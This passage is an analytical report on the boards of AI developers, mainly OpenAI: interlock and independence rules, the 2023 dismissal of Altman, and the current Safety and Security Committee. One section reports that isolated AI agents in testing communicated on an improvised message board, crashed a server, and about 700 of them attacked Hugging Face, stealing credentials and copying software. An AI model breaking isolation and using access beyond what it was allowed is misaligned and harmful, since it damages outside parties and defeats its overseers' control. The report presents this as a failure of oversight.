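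A company would still be unwise to rely on an observer's seat at a competitor. The statement dates from the last days of the Biden administration, but both Republican commissioners at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supported most of it, including Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman later that month. In the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he objected only to a further argument that interlocks can violate the separate federal ban on unfair methods of competition. Cadwalader's *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws' Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates* therefore describes the commission as unanimous on observers. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *All A-Board?* (2026) notes that the agencies also apply Section 8 to limited liability companies, although the statute mentions only corporations.

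Enforcement has continued under the new leadership, mostly through resignations. Three directors left Sevita Health, a provider of disability services, after the FTC objected that they also sat on the board of a competitor, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Continues Clayton Section 8 Enforcement Efforts on Interlocking Directorates* (2025). Paul, Weiss' *US Antitrust Agencies Continue to Focus on Interlocking Directorates* explains that regulators learn of interlocks from tips, their own monitoring and academic studies, and that companies notifying them of a merger must now supply information about their officers and directors. Regulators would probably soon notice an overlap between AI developers' boards because those boards are so prominent.

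### Nonprofit boards

Section 5227 of California's Corporations Code allows no more than 49% of the directors of a nonprofit public benefit corporation to be "interested persons". These corporations are charities and, unlike Delaware's public benefit corporations, have no shareholders. The term "interested persons" covers only people the charity has paid for work in the past 12 months, apart from reasonable directors' fees, and their close relatives. Owning stakes in several AI companies would therefore not make a director an interested person.

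Section 5233 covers such an investor better. It applies when the charity makes a deal in which a director has a material financial interest, and it is more demanding than Delaware's Section 144. Unless the attorney general or a court approves the deal, the charity generally has to show all of the following:

1. It made the deal for its own benefit.
2. The terms were fair and reasonable.
3. A majority of all the directors in office approved it beforehand, knowing the facts and without counting the interested director's vote.
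4. The board had looked into alternatives and found that it couldn't reasonably get a better arrangement.

A Delaware company can skip the search for alternatives if its disinterested directors approve the deal properly.

Few people can enforce Section 5233. They include the attorney general, the charity itself or a member suing in its name, a director, an officer, and anyone the attorney general authorises. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, also sued under this section, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed that claim too, because they were no longer members of the nonprofit. The judge didn't have to decide how far California's rules on directors bind OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation operating in California. If they do bind it, an outsider who suspects self-dealing has to persuade the attorney general or an insider to act.

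### Nasdaq's test of independence

Nasdaq's Rule 5605 disqualifies several kinds of people from being independent directors, including anyone the company has employed in the past three years and anyone it has paid more than $120,000 in a year for work other than serving as a director. It also disqualifies any partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organisation whose payments to or from the company for property or services exceeded a set limit in the current financial year or any of the past three. The limit is 5% of the recipient's gross revenue or $200,000, whichever is more.

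To count as independent, a director must pass these tests, and the board must also conclude that the director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. A director who fails the tests may still serve on the board but doesn't count towards the required majority of independent directors.

A controlled company is one in which a person, a group or another company holds more than half of the votes for directors. It does not need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees for executive pay and nominations. It must still have an independent audit committee, and its independent directors must meet regularly without the others. Anthropic, as a controlled company, could therefore fill most of its board with customers and suppliers without breaking Nasdaq's rules.

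### A customer's chief executive joins the board

An insurance company pays an AI developer $300 million a year for models that handle claims. The developer is listed on Nasdaq and wants the insurer's chief executive as a director. Antitrust law doesn't prevent the appointment, because the two companies don't compete, and neither does Delaware law. A company can set qualifications for directors in its charter or bylaws, including a ban on large customers, but the law doesn't require it to.

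Whether the chief executive counts as independent depends on the developer's revenue, because Nasdaq compares the $300 million with the revenue of the company that receives it. The dividing line is $6 billion. The director fails the test if the developer's revenue is $4 billion, since the payments are 7.5% of that, but passes if it is $50 billion, where they are 0.6%. A fast-growing developer also has to check earlier years. If its revenue was $4 billion two years ago and the insurer was already paying $300 million, the director still fails today.

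The result would be different under the New York Stock Exchange's rule, which sets the limit at 2% of the revenue of the director's own company. If the insurer takes in $20 billion a year, the payments are 1.5% of its revenue, and the director passes the test regardless of the developer's size.

Nasdaq's test measures how much the developer depends on the customer, not what the director stands to gain. The insurer, which pays the director's salary, would save $30 million from a 10% discount whether the developer earned $4 billion or $50 billion. The "independent" label is therefore weak evidence of how this director would behave when the contract comes up for renewal.

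**Disclosure** comes before that vote, because approval by the other directors protects the deal only if they know the material facts, such as the size of the contract, the terms the insurer wants and whether the chief executive's bonus depends on them. Nasdaq requires a listed company's audit committee, or another independent group of directors, to review deals with insiders. Federal securities rules require the company to report publicly any deal above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. Directors usually fill in a questionnaire about their ties. Since 2025, the Delaware State Senate's act has let shareholders with a proper purpose ask to see those questionnaires and board minutes.

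If the developer earns $50 billion and its board has found the director independent, courts will start by presuming that the director has no stake in the renewal. A shareholder could easily rebut that presumption by pointing to the director's job at the insurer. The presumption would be much harder to rebut for a vote on how long to store all customers' data, or on a price cut for every large buyer. The insurer might gain a lot from either, but so would many other customers, and the board may not see a conflict.

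**Withholding papers** from a director is difficult, because directors have a right to examine company records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. If the company refuses, it has to prove that the purpose is improper. A court can limit what the director sees. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery described three situations in which a board can keep its lawyers' advice from a director: an earlier agreement allows it, the board has openly set up a committee to handle the matter, or the director has so clearly become an opponent that they can't expect the lawyers to be advising them too. The developer would do best to agree with the director, before the appointment, that they won't receive papers on its pricing strategy or its negotiations with insurers. The law doesn't require such an agreement, and many boards don't think of it until there is a dispute.

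**Recusal** is also a custom rather than a legal requirement in most cases. Section 144 would let the chief executive stay and vote on the renewal if a majority of the disinterested directors also approved it. Boards usually ask the director to leave anyway, because a judge or journalist will trust the decision more and colleagues can speak freely about how much the insurer would pay. The board can't simply outvote a director who refuses to leave, but it can hand the contract to a committee that excludes them.

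The chief executive has the same problem at the insurer. They may know from a board meeting that the developer will cut its prices in March, while the insurer's staff are about to sign at the old price. The chief executive owes loyalty to both companies and can't properly use the information to help one at the other's expense. Disclosure to the developer's board doesn't remove this problem. Leaving the negotiation to a deputy helps, provided the chief executive doesn't hint at waiting until March.

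The law may require the chief executive to resign from one of the two posts if the insurer starts competing with the developer. Suppose the insurer begins selling its own claims-handling model to other insurers. If its total sales are $20 billion, it stays exempt from Section 8 while sales of that model are below $400 million, or 2% of the total. Once they exceed that and no other exemption applies, the chief executive has a year to give up one of the posts.

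Short of that, Delaware law doesn't require a conflicted director to resign, and fellow directors generally can't remove one. A company can prepare for this by asking the director, on appointment, for a resignation letter that takes effect if the customer launches a competing product. The Delaware Code allows resignations that depend on a future event, but it expressly lets a director make one irrevocable only if that event is failing to win enough votes for re-election. The chief executive might therefore be able to withdraw the letter before the launch.

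## OpenAI's board from 2015 to November 2023

When members of OpenAI's first board had conflicts of interest, they usually left the board. Four people with ties to other AI companies left between 2018 and March 2023. In November 2023 the remaining directors dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Much of the evidence about that board comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Several former directors testified under oath in the case.

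### Who sat on the board

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with Musk and Altman as its only directors. Altman said at the time that he had "very little" experience with nonprofits. From 2019, the nonprofit's board also governed a for-profit subsidiary that took investors' money. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reconstructs the board's membership from tax filings, company announcements and press reports. Some dates are approximate because the filings are sometimes inconsistent (the 2017 filing counts eight directors but names six). The perspectives assigned to directors are judgments based on their careers.

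| Director | On the board | Main role at the time | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2015–Feb 2018 | Chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | None of the four; donor and industrialist |
| Sam Altman | 2015–Nov 2023 | Start-up investor, then OpenAI's chief executive | None of the four; management |
| Chris Clark | about 2016–2018 | OpenAI's chief operating officer | None of the four; management |
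| Holden Karnofsky | 2017–2021 | Head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy | Safety |
| Greg Brockman | 2017–Nov 2023 | OpenAI's technology chief, later president | Technical |
| Ilya Sutskever | 2017–Nov 2023 | OpenAI's research director, later chief scientist | Technical |
| Reid Hoffman | 2018–Mar 2023 | Venture capitalist | Customer, through companies he had backed |
| Adam D'Angelo | from Apr 2018 | Chief executive of Quora | Technical and customer |
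| Sue Yoon | Sept 2018–Nov 2019 | Adviser at a venture capital firm | None of the four |
| Tasha McCauley | Nov 2018–Nov 2023 | Technology entrepreneur | Safety |
| Shivon Zilis | 2020–Mar 2023 | Executive at Musk's companies | Technical, from an investor's side |
| Will Hurd | May 2021–July 2023 | Former member of Congress | Policy |
| Helen Toner | Sept 2021–Nov 2023 | Researcher at Georgetown University | Safety and policy |

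The two directors who knew OpenAI's models best, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company. D'Angelo, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, had the strongest engineering background among the outside directors. No director came from government until Hurd joined in 2021. No director represented customers, though some ran or invested in companies that might use OpenAI's software.

### Five conflicts and their remedies

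OpenAI announced in February 2018 that Musk was leaving to avoid a potential conflict with Tesla, which was developing its own AI. A struggle for control seems to have been at least as important. In 2017 the founders had considered a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would hold a majority stake and appoint four of twelve directors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Brockman and Sutskever refused to let any one person have control, according to emails shown in court (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Altman testified that Musk had lost confidence in OpenAI and also wanted to work on AI at Tesla without a conflict (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

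Musk's resignation ended his conflict of interest as a director, but his rivalry with OpenAI continued. Altman testified that Musk tried to recruit OpenAI's staff. OpenAI was short of money. Musk had suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and the company raised just under $50 million in 2018, half its target.

After Musk left the board, he still had a contact at OpenAI in Shivon Zilis, an unpaid adviser who also worked for three of his companies. She asked him whether to "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or to distance herself, and he told her to stay close, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. She joined the board in 2020. She and Musk had twins in 2021 and agreed to keep his paternity confidential. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. The board considered the matter and let her stay.

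Altman called that decision "a close call". He had kept Zilis on the board to try to stay friendly with Musk, so the relationship that created her conflict of interest was also part of her value to OpenAI. Zilis testified that she didn't discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was a director. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that she kept him informed of the company's decisions after he left. Both could be true if she stopped informing him in 2020, but her fellow directors largely had to rely on her word. She voted for a $10 billion contract with Microsoft that Musk later attacked in court, and left the board in March 2023. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, soon afterwards.

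Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board after Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017. His role was to help oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. His wife, Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky resigned in autumn 2021, citing the potential conflict, but by then at least eight months had passed since Amodei left OpenAI. Recusing himself would hardly have worked, because almost anything the board discussed could have helped Anthropic. The board lost little expertise when he resigned, since Helen Toner, another specialist in AI risk who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined in September.

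Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, resigned from the board in March 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments. Companies that Greylock had backed may have been using OpenAI's software, and in 2022 Hoffman had co-founded Inflection AI, a rival chatbot developer. If he had stayed, he would have had to withdraw from decisions on prices, access and new products. His resignation solved that problem, but the board lost a director who had built a large technology company.

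D'Angelo stayed on the board. His company Quora runs Poe, which gives subscribers access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI. Quora is therefore a customer of OpenAI and, in some respects, a competitor. Fan and Nguyen count this as a conflict, though they note that D'Angelo has described Poe as more of a collaborator. The board didn't publish any limits on what he could see or vote on. He voted to dismiss Altman, and it is hard to say which way Poe would have swayed him. Turmoil at OpenAI might have helped Poe compete with ChatGPT, but it also threatened one of Poe's main suppliers. Keeping D'Angelo meant the board retained its strongest outside technologist, but it left his motives open to question.

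Fan and Nguyen also see a problem in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. They link Karnofsky, Toner and McCauley to it and argue that it may have swayed their decisions and narrowed the board's range of views. A narrow range of views is a fair worry on a small board, but believing that AI is dangerous is quite different from owning part of a rival, and OpenAI was a charity that had promised to develop AI safely. If a board disqualified people for this belief, it would have few candidates for safety director.

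### From nine directors to six

At the end of 2022 the board had nine members, of whom three were employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and six were outsiders. Hoffman and Zilis left in March 2023, and Hurd left in July to run for president. OpenAI hadn't replaced any of them by November, so the board had three employees and three outsiders.

When the board shrank from nine members to six, the outside directors lost the power to dismiss the chief executive on their own. The six outsiders on the larger board could have done it without any employee's support, because a majority was five. The three who remained needed an employee's vote to reach a majority of four. Sutskever gave them that vote, but he turned against the decision within three days.

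### What the directors said they hadn't been told

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She said this didn't surprise her because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". Zilis testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice.

Other complaints involved safety checks. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board, separate from the board of directors, to review risky models before release. According to Toner, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. OpenAI then released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a review, and Altman told the directors that the model didn't need one.

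The directors also lacked full information about the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI launched the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, using money from Microsoft and other outsiders. By 2023 its assets were worth about $325 million. Altman controlled the fund until 2024. Toner said on a podcast that year that Altman had never told the board he owned it. Altman testified that he controlled it temporarily, because giving control to an executive with OpenAI equity would have had adverse tax consequences, and that he never received any money from the fund.

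Even if Altman made no money from OpenAI's investment fund, directors had reason to want to know who controlled it. Whoever ran the fund had the final say on which start-ups got money, and some of those start-ups were likely to build on OpenAI's models. If Altman's dismissal had lasted, he might also have controlled the fund after leaving the company.

Altman also had a complaint about Toner, who co-wrote a paper on AI safety in October 2023 that mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Altman asked to speak to her and was concerned about the paper because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Both had a point, because a researcher who can't publish criticism of the industry loses some of the standing that makes her useful as a safety director, but a regulator can quote a director's criticism against the company.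 The board might have prevented the quarrel by agreeing with Toner, when she joined, on how to handle publications that mentioned OpenAI.

The board learned much more once executives began talking to directors without Altman. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Newsday reported that he raised them with Toner and wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, described Altman as saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). McCauley testified that directors had "real doubts that we could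 trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman blamed "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and denied trying to deceive the board, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

These witnesses weren't neutral. Musk's lawyers also represented Zilis, whose answers in court sometimes differed from those in her deposition, and Sutskever and Murati have both since founded competing AI companies. But Sutskever's and Murati's descriptions of Altman broadly match those of the outside directors, even though Sutskever came to regret the dismissal and Murati wanted Altman back. Altman's denial is also mostly about his intentions, and doesn't settle how much the directors knew.

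In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive who values control withholds information from a tough board. The testimony is consistent with that explanation, but also with a busy executive neglecting the board. Either way, OpenAI's directors seem to have had no dependable source of information besides Altman until his deputies came forward.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, the board told Altman by video call that it was dismissing him, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman testified that the directors wouldn't explain further and that he warned them their announcement would cause chaos. The board also removed Brockman, who hadn't been at the meeting, as chair, and he resigned as president the same day. Microsoft heard about the dismissal a minute before the public did.

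The board made Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her on Sunday with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about an "evil coup". On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned.

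In their letter, the employees told the directors, "You did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI." Sutskever signed it too. The employees also asked for two new independent directors and named Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Will Hurd, who had left the board four months earlier, so they evidently didn't object to outside directors in general.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman and Brockman didn't immediately get their board seats back.

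### The WilmerHale review and the trial

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their authority and had expected the dismissal to ease management problems without destabilising the company. It also found that they had acted hastily, without making a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

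That conclusion leaves open whether the dismissal was reasonable, because a board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive without being forced to. Taylor, by then the board's chair, told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). OpenAI had rehired Altman before the review began, and it didn't publish the full report, so outsiders can't compare the summary with the evidence. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the affair was that the public never learned what had really happened.

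According to the summary, worries about product safety did not cause the dismissal. Toner's testimony is compatible with this, because she complained mainly that Altman gave the board poor information, some of which was about safety. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, thought a board can't tolerate a chief executive who skips a safety review and falsely says that none was needed, even if the model turns out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts, and OpenAI called three experts to rebut him.

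The court dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late, so it never decided who was right about 2023. The advisory jury had taken less than two hours to agree unanimously that the claims were too late, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. One of Musk's lawyers said he would appeal.

### Why the dismissal failed

The employees' letter blamed the board's incompetence, and WilmerHale's findings partly support that. More experienced directors would probably have prepared a detailed explanation, warned Microsoft and checked that the interim chief executive supported them. Murati testified that the board hadn't followed "a process that could be trusted". But the board had business experience, since D'Angelo ran Quora and McCauley had run a start-up. Managing the removal of a popular chief executive is a rarer skill, and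 outside lawyers and advisers can help a board with it.

Poor information better explains why the directors lost trust in Altman, and it may also have undermined his dismissal. They had heard complaints about him from a few senior executives, but apparently had little idea how several hundred other employees would react.

Fan and Nguyen put more weight on the board's lack of power. They argue that the board had no strong way to check a dominant chief executive and that investors and employees forced it to take him back. I think this best explains the reversal.

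Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it could offer jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. Many employees also had a financial stake in OpenAI that could have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed. More expertise on the board wouldn't have changed either fact. But the directors could have strengthened their position somewhat by giving specific reasons on the first day. Some employees might then have hesitated to sign the letter, and Murati might have supported the board.

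One case can't show whether a different mix of directors would have done better. Had Hoffman and Hurd still been on the board, they might have blocked the dismissal, delayed it or made it permanent. Within a few months the board shrank and lost much of its outside business and government experience, so it is impossible to separate the effects of these changes. Altman's return shows that employees and investors wanted him back, but it doesn't prove that the directors misjudged him. Few chief executives could take almost their entire staff to another employer within a weekend, and a board facing a less popular one might well have prevailed.

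## OpenAI's board since November 2023

When Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, OpenAI's board consisted of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. None of them worked for OpenAI or specialised in AI safety. Three years later, the OpenAI Foundation has 11 directors. Nine of them also make up the board of OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models. The other two, who are the Foundation board's AI safety researchers, have no vote at OpenAI Group.

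### Rebuilding the board

Taylor had been chief technology officer of Facebook and co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. He had also chaired Twitter's board during its sale to Musk, which gave him experience of boardroom fights at a technology company. Summers had experience in economics and the federal government.

Altman returned to the board in March 2024, after WilmerHale finished its review. Three others joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a doctor who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. They had far more experience of large organisations than most of the directors who dismissed Altman. But the board still had no specialist in AI safety, and went without one for almost nine months in total.

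Paul Nakasone joined in June 2024. He had led the National Security Agency until that February and was the longest-serving head of US Cyber Command, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board*. His background is useful to OpenAI because foreign governments would like to steal its models. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, followed in August. OpenAI said it was adding expertise in AI safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2023, Kolter had helped show that a computer could automatically find strings of nonsense text that made chatbots ignore their safeguards.

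In January 2025 the board added Adebayo Ogunlesi, who runs the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners and knows how to finance data centres. Simo agreed that year to run OpenAI's applications business and then gave up her seat. Summers resigned in November 2025, after Congress released his emails with Jeffrey Epstein.

David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards on 21 July 2026. Dina read their appointment as preparation for a stock market listing, perhaps in 2027. The OpenAI Foundation noted that Vince had also been chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs. On the day they were appointed, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Seven weeks later, the Foundation appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

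### The two boards today

The perspectives in this table are judgments based on the directors' careers.

| Foundation director | Joined | Main role or background | Perspective | Seat at OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | Nov 2023 | Chief executive of Sierra | Technical and customer | Director |
| Sam Altman | Mar 2024, for the second time | Chief executive of OpenAI | None of the four; management | Director |
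| Adam D'Angelo | Apr 2018 | Chief executive of Quora | Technical and customer | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Mar 2024 | Doctor, former head of the Gates Foundation | None of the four; medicine and philanthropy | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Mar 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | None of the four; law | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general | Policy | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Aug 2024 | Professor at Carnegie Mellon | Technical and safety | Observer |
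| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Jan 2025 | Infrastructure investor | None of the four; finance | Director |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Chief executive of Nubank | Customer | Director |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chief executive of BNY | Customer | Director |
| Paul Christiano | Sept 2026 | Alignment researcher | Technical, safety and policy | Observer |

Four of OpenAI Group's nine directors run companies that buy from OpenAI. They would probably still take part in a decision about prices or data-retention rules for business customers in general, since many other companies would be affected in the same way. If all four stayed out, the remaining directors would be Altman, a doctor, a lawyer, a retired general and an infrastructure investor. Those five would be just enough for a quorum, but only Altman would know the technology well. Kolter and Christiano could attend and explain things, but they couldn't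 vote.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI negotiated for nearly a year with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, before it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. The next day, the Delaware Department of Justice announced that Delaware's attorney general had issued a Statement of No Objection (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

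Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose report comes from lawyers and advocates at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and at Encode AI, counts 20 commitments in the agreements. Besides leaving the Foundation in control and barring OpenAI Group's directors from weighing shareholders' returns on safety and security issues, the agreements require that:

- the chair of the Safety and Security Committee sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe OpenAI Group's meetings;
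- at least one more Foundation director has no seat on OpenAI Group's board within a year;
- most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent, as are all members of its committees on audit and risk, pay, and nominations;
- directors who serve on both boards take yearly training in their duties to each;
- OpenAI Group gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge;
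- OpenAI Group publishes a report every year on its progress towards the mission.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the boards as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because a separate Foundation board would know less about the company. But directors who have approved a launch plan at OpenAI Group are poorly placed to question it at the Foundation. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

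OpenAI first said an existing Foundation director would give up their seat at OpenAI Group to meet the one-year deadline. Instead, the Foundation appointed Christiano about seven weeks before the deadline. Either method complies, but appointing someone new let all the current directors keep their votes at the company. A critical review, *OpenAI Report Card*, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

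The meaning of "safety and security issues" may matter more than the overlap. In a November 2025 assessment, Not For Private Gain noted that the attorneys general define the term to include everything the Safety and Security Committee's members do and decide. That definition clearly covers a decision to block a release, but less clearly covers OpenAI Group's budget for monitoring its models or a contract that commits the company to a launch date. If it excludes these, directors can consider shareholders' returns when making choices that largely determine how safe a later release will be.

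### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up the committee on 28 May 2024 with four directors: Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Bajwa and Sriram of Reuters reported that several employees were also members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices, and at first it could only make recommendations to the full board.

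Earlier that month OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and the team's two leaders had left. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman would lead a new team with the same task. His presence would have given the committee quick access to information, but it also meant employees had to voice doubts about a launch in front of the person who wanted it.

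Altman stayed on the committee for less than four months. In September 2024 he and Taylor left, Kolter became chair, and the board gave the committee the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman remained. With Christiano, the committee appears to have five members, three of whom also vote on OpenAI Group's board. One of those three is D'Angelo. His Poe service sells access to OpenAI's models, which gives him an interest in when new ones come out.

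Under the 2025 agreements, the committee belongs to the Foundation's board and has a contractual right to approve or reject OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI hasn't published the contract. Kolter testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back.

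This testimony is the best evidence that the committee has real power, and it weakens Weissman's objection. It would be stronger if Kolter had said which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has only asked for short delays that caused them little trouble.

### The committee and the Hugging Face incident

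The power to stop a release was of little use in the most serious incident of 2026, because it took place while OpenAI was still training and testing the models. Not For Private Gain's report pieces together what happened from OpenAI's disclosures, outside investigations and the press:

1. By 12 May, AI agents that were meant to work in isolation were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed this in May but didn't grasp what it meant.
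2. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
3. On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
4. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private software.
5. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

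The committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it could have ordered the company to stop the tests. But it would have had to know about the message board or the crashed server, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone told it. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 10 September, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a republished TechCrunch article.

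Most of the known response came from management. In August, OpenAI said it was expanding its monitoring, was slowing some of its most advanced training runs, and had taken a two-week pause. On 1 September it announced that its next model, Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

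OpenAI released Astra within days. The committee has the final say on releases, so it presumably agreed to the release, about six weeks after the company admitted to the Hugging Face attack. The committee may well have had good reasons, since OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime, but outsiders can't judge them because neither the committee nor the company has published the committee's reasoning.

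In November OpenAI began giving outside assessors access to its models on its own premises. The assessors come from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors would be most useful to the committee if they could report to it directly.

### Critics' complaints and OpenAI's answers

Not For Private Gain rated five of the 20 commitments as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight more, mostly because nothing suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially breached: that only the mission counts in safety decisions, that the Foundation gets staff and resources, and that OpenAI Group's board has an independent majority. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

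The complaint about staff seems the most serious. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the report found no public sign that anyone at the Foundation works full-time on overseeing the company, although the Foundation has hired several people to make grants. If a few employees had reported to Kolter, they could have read the incident logs in June and asked why agents in separate tests were communicating with one another. Part-time directors are unlikely to do that themselves, however expert they are.

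Taylor had given a partial answer at the trial in May, when he testified that OpenAI Group "does AI research and ensures safety", while the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". It makes sense for most safety work to happen where the models are, but somebody has to check that work for the Foundation, and the agreements give that job to one of its committees.

The report also objected that OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dated from April 2025 and set out no safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had already said in August that it would update the framework. Christiano's appointment on 9 September then met the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply to the remaining points.

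The critics' case that the board lacks independence is weaker in law than in substance. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, and the agreements let OpenAI Group's board decide whether a director's outside interests matter. But by the report's count, six directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. All six sit on OpenAI Group's board and hold two-thirds of its votes.

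### Directors who run customers

Taylor chairs both of OpenAI's boards while running Sierra, a company he co-founded that builds customer-service chatbots on OpenAI's models. He said in 2024 that he would recuse himself where the two companies' interests overlapped. The overlap has grown since then because OpenAI now also sells AI agents to businesses. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Sierra is an official partner for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for such agents.

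Recusal works less well for a chair than for other directors. A chair usually helps set the agenda, so Taylor could influence whether the board discussed a competing product. Another director could handle agenda items about business agents. Federal law on interlocks might also force Taylor to choose between his posts if OpenAI and Sierra competed on a large enough scale.

Nubank and BNY are both OpenAI customers, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI profiles them on its website. The OpenAI Foundation described Vélez's and Vince's careers at length when it appointed them, but didn't mention that their banks were customers. The banks' payments are probably too small a part of OpenAI's revenue to make either man fail Nasdaq's test of independence if OpenAI Group lists there. The two directors can easily stay out of decisions on their own banks' contracts, but it would be harder to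 keep them from learning about products and prices that would interest any bank.

### Altman's investments and the Cerebras contract

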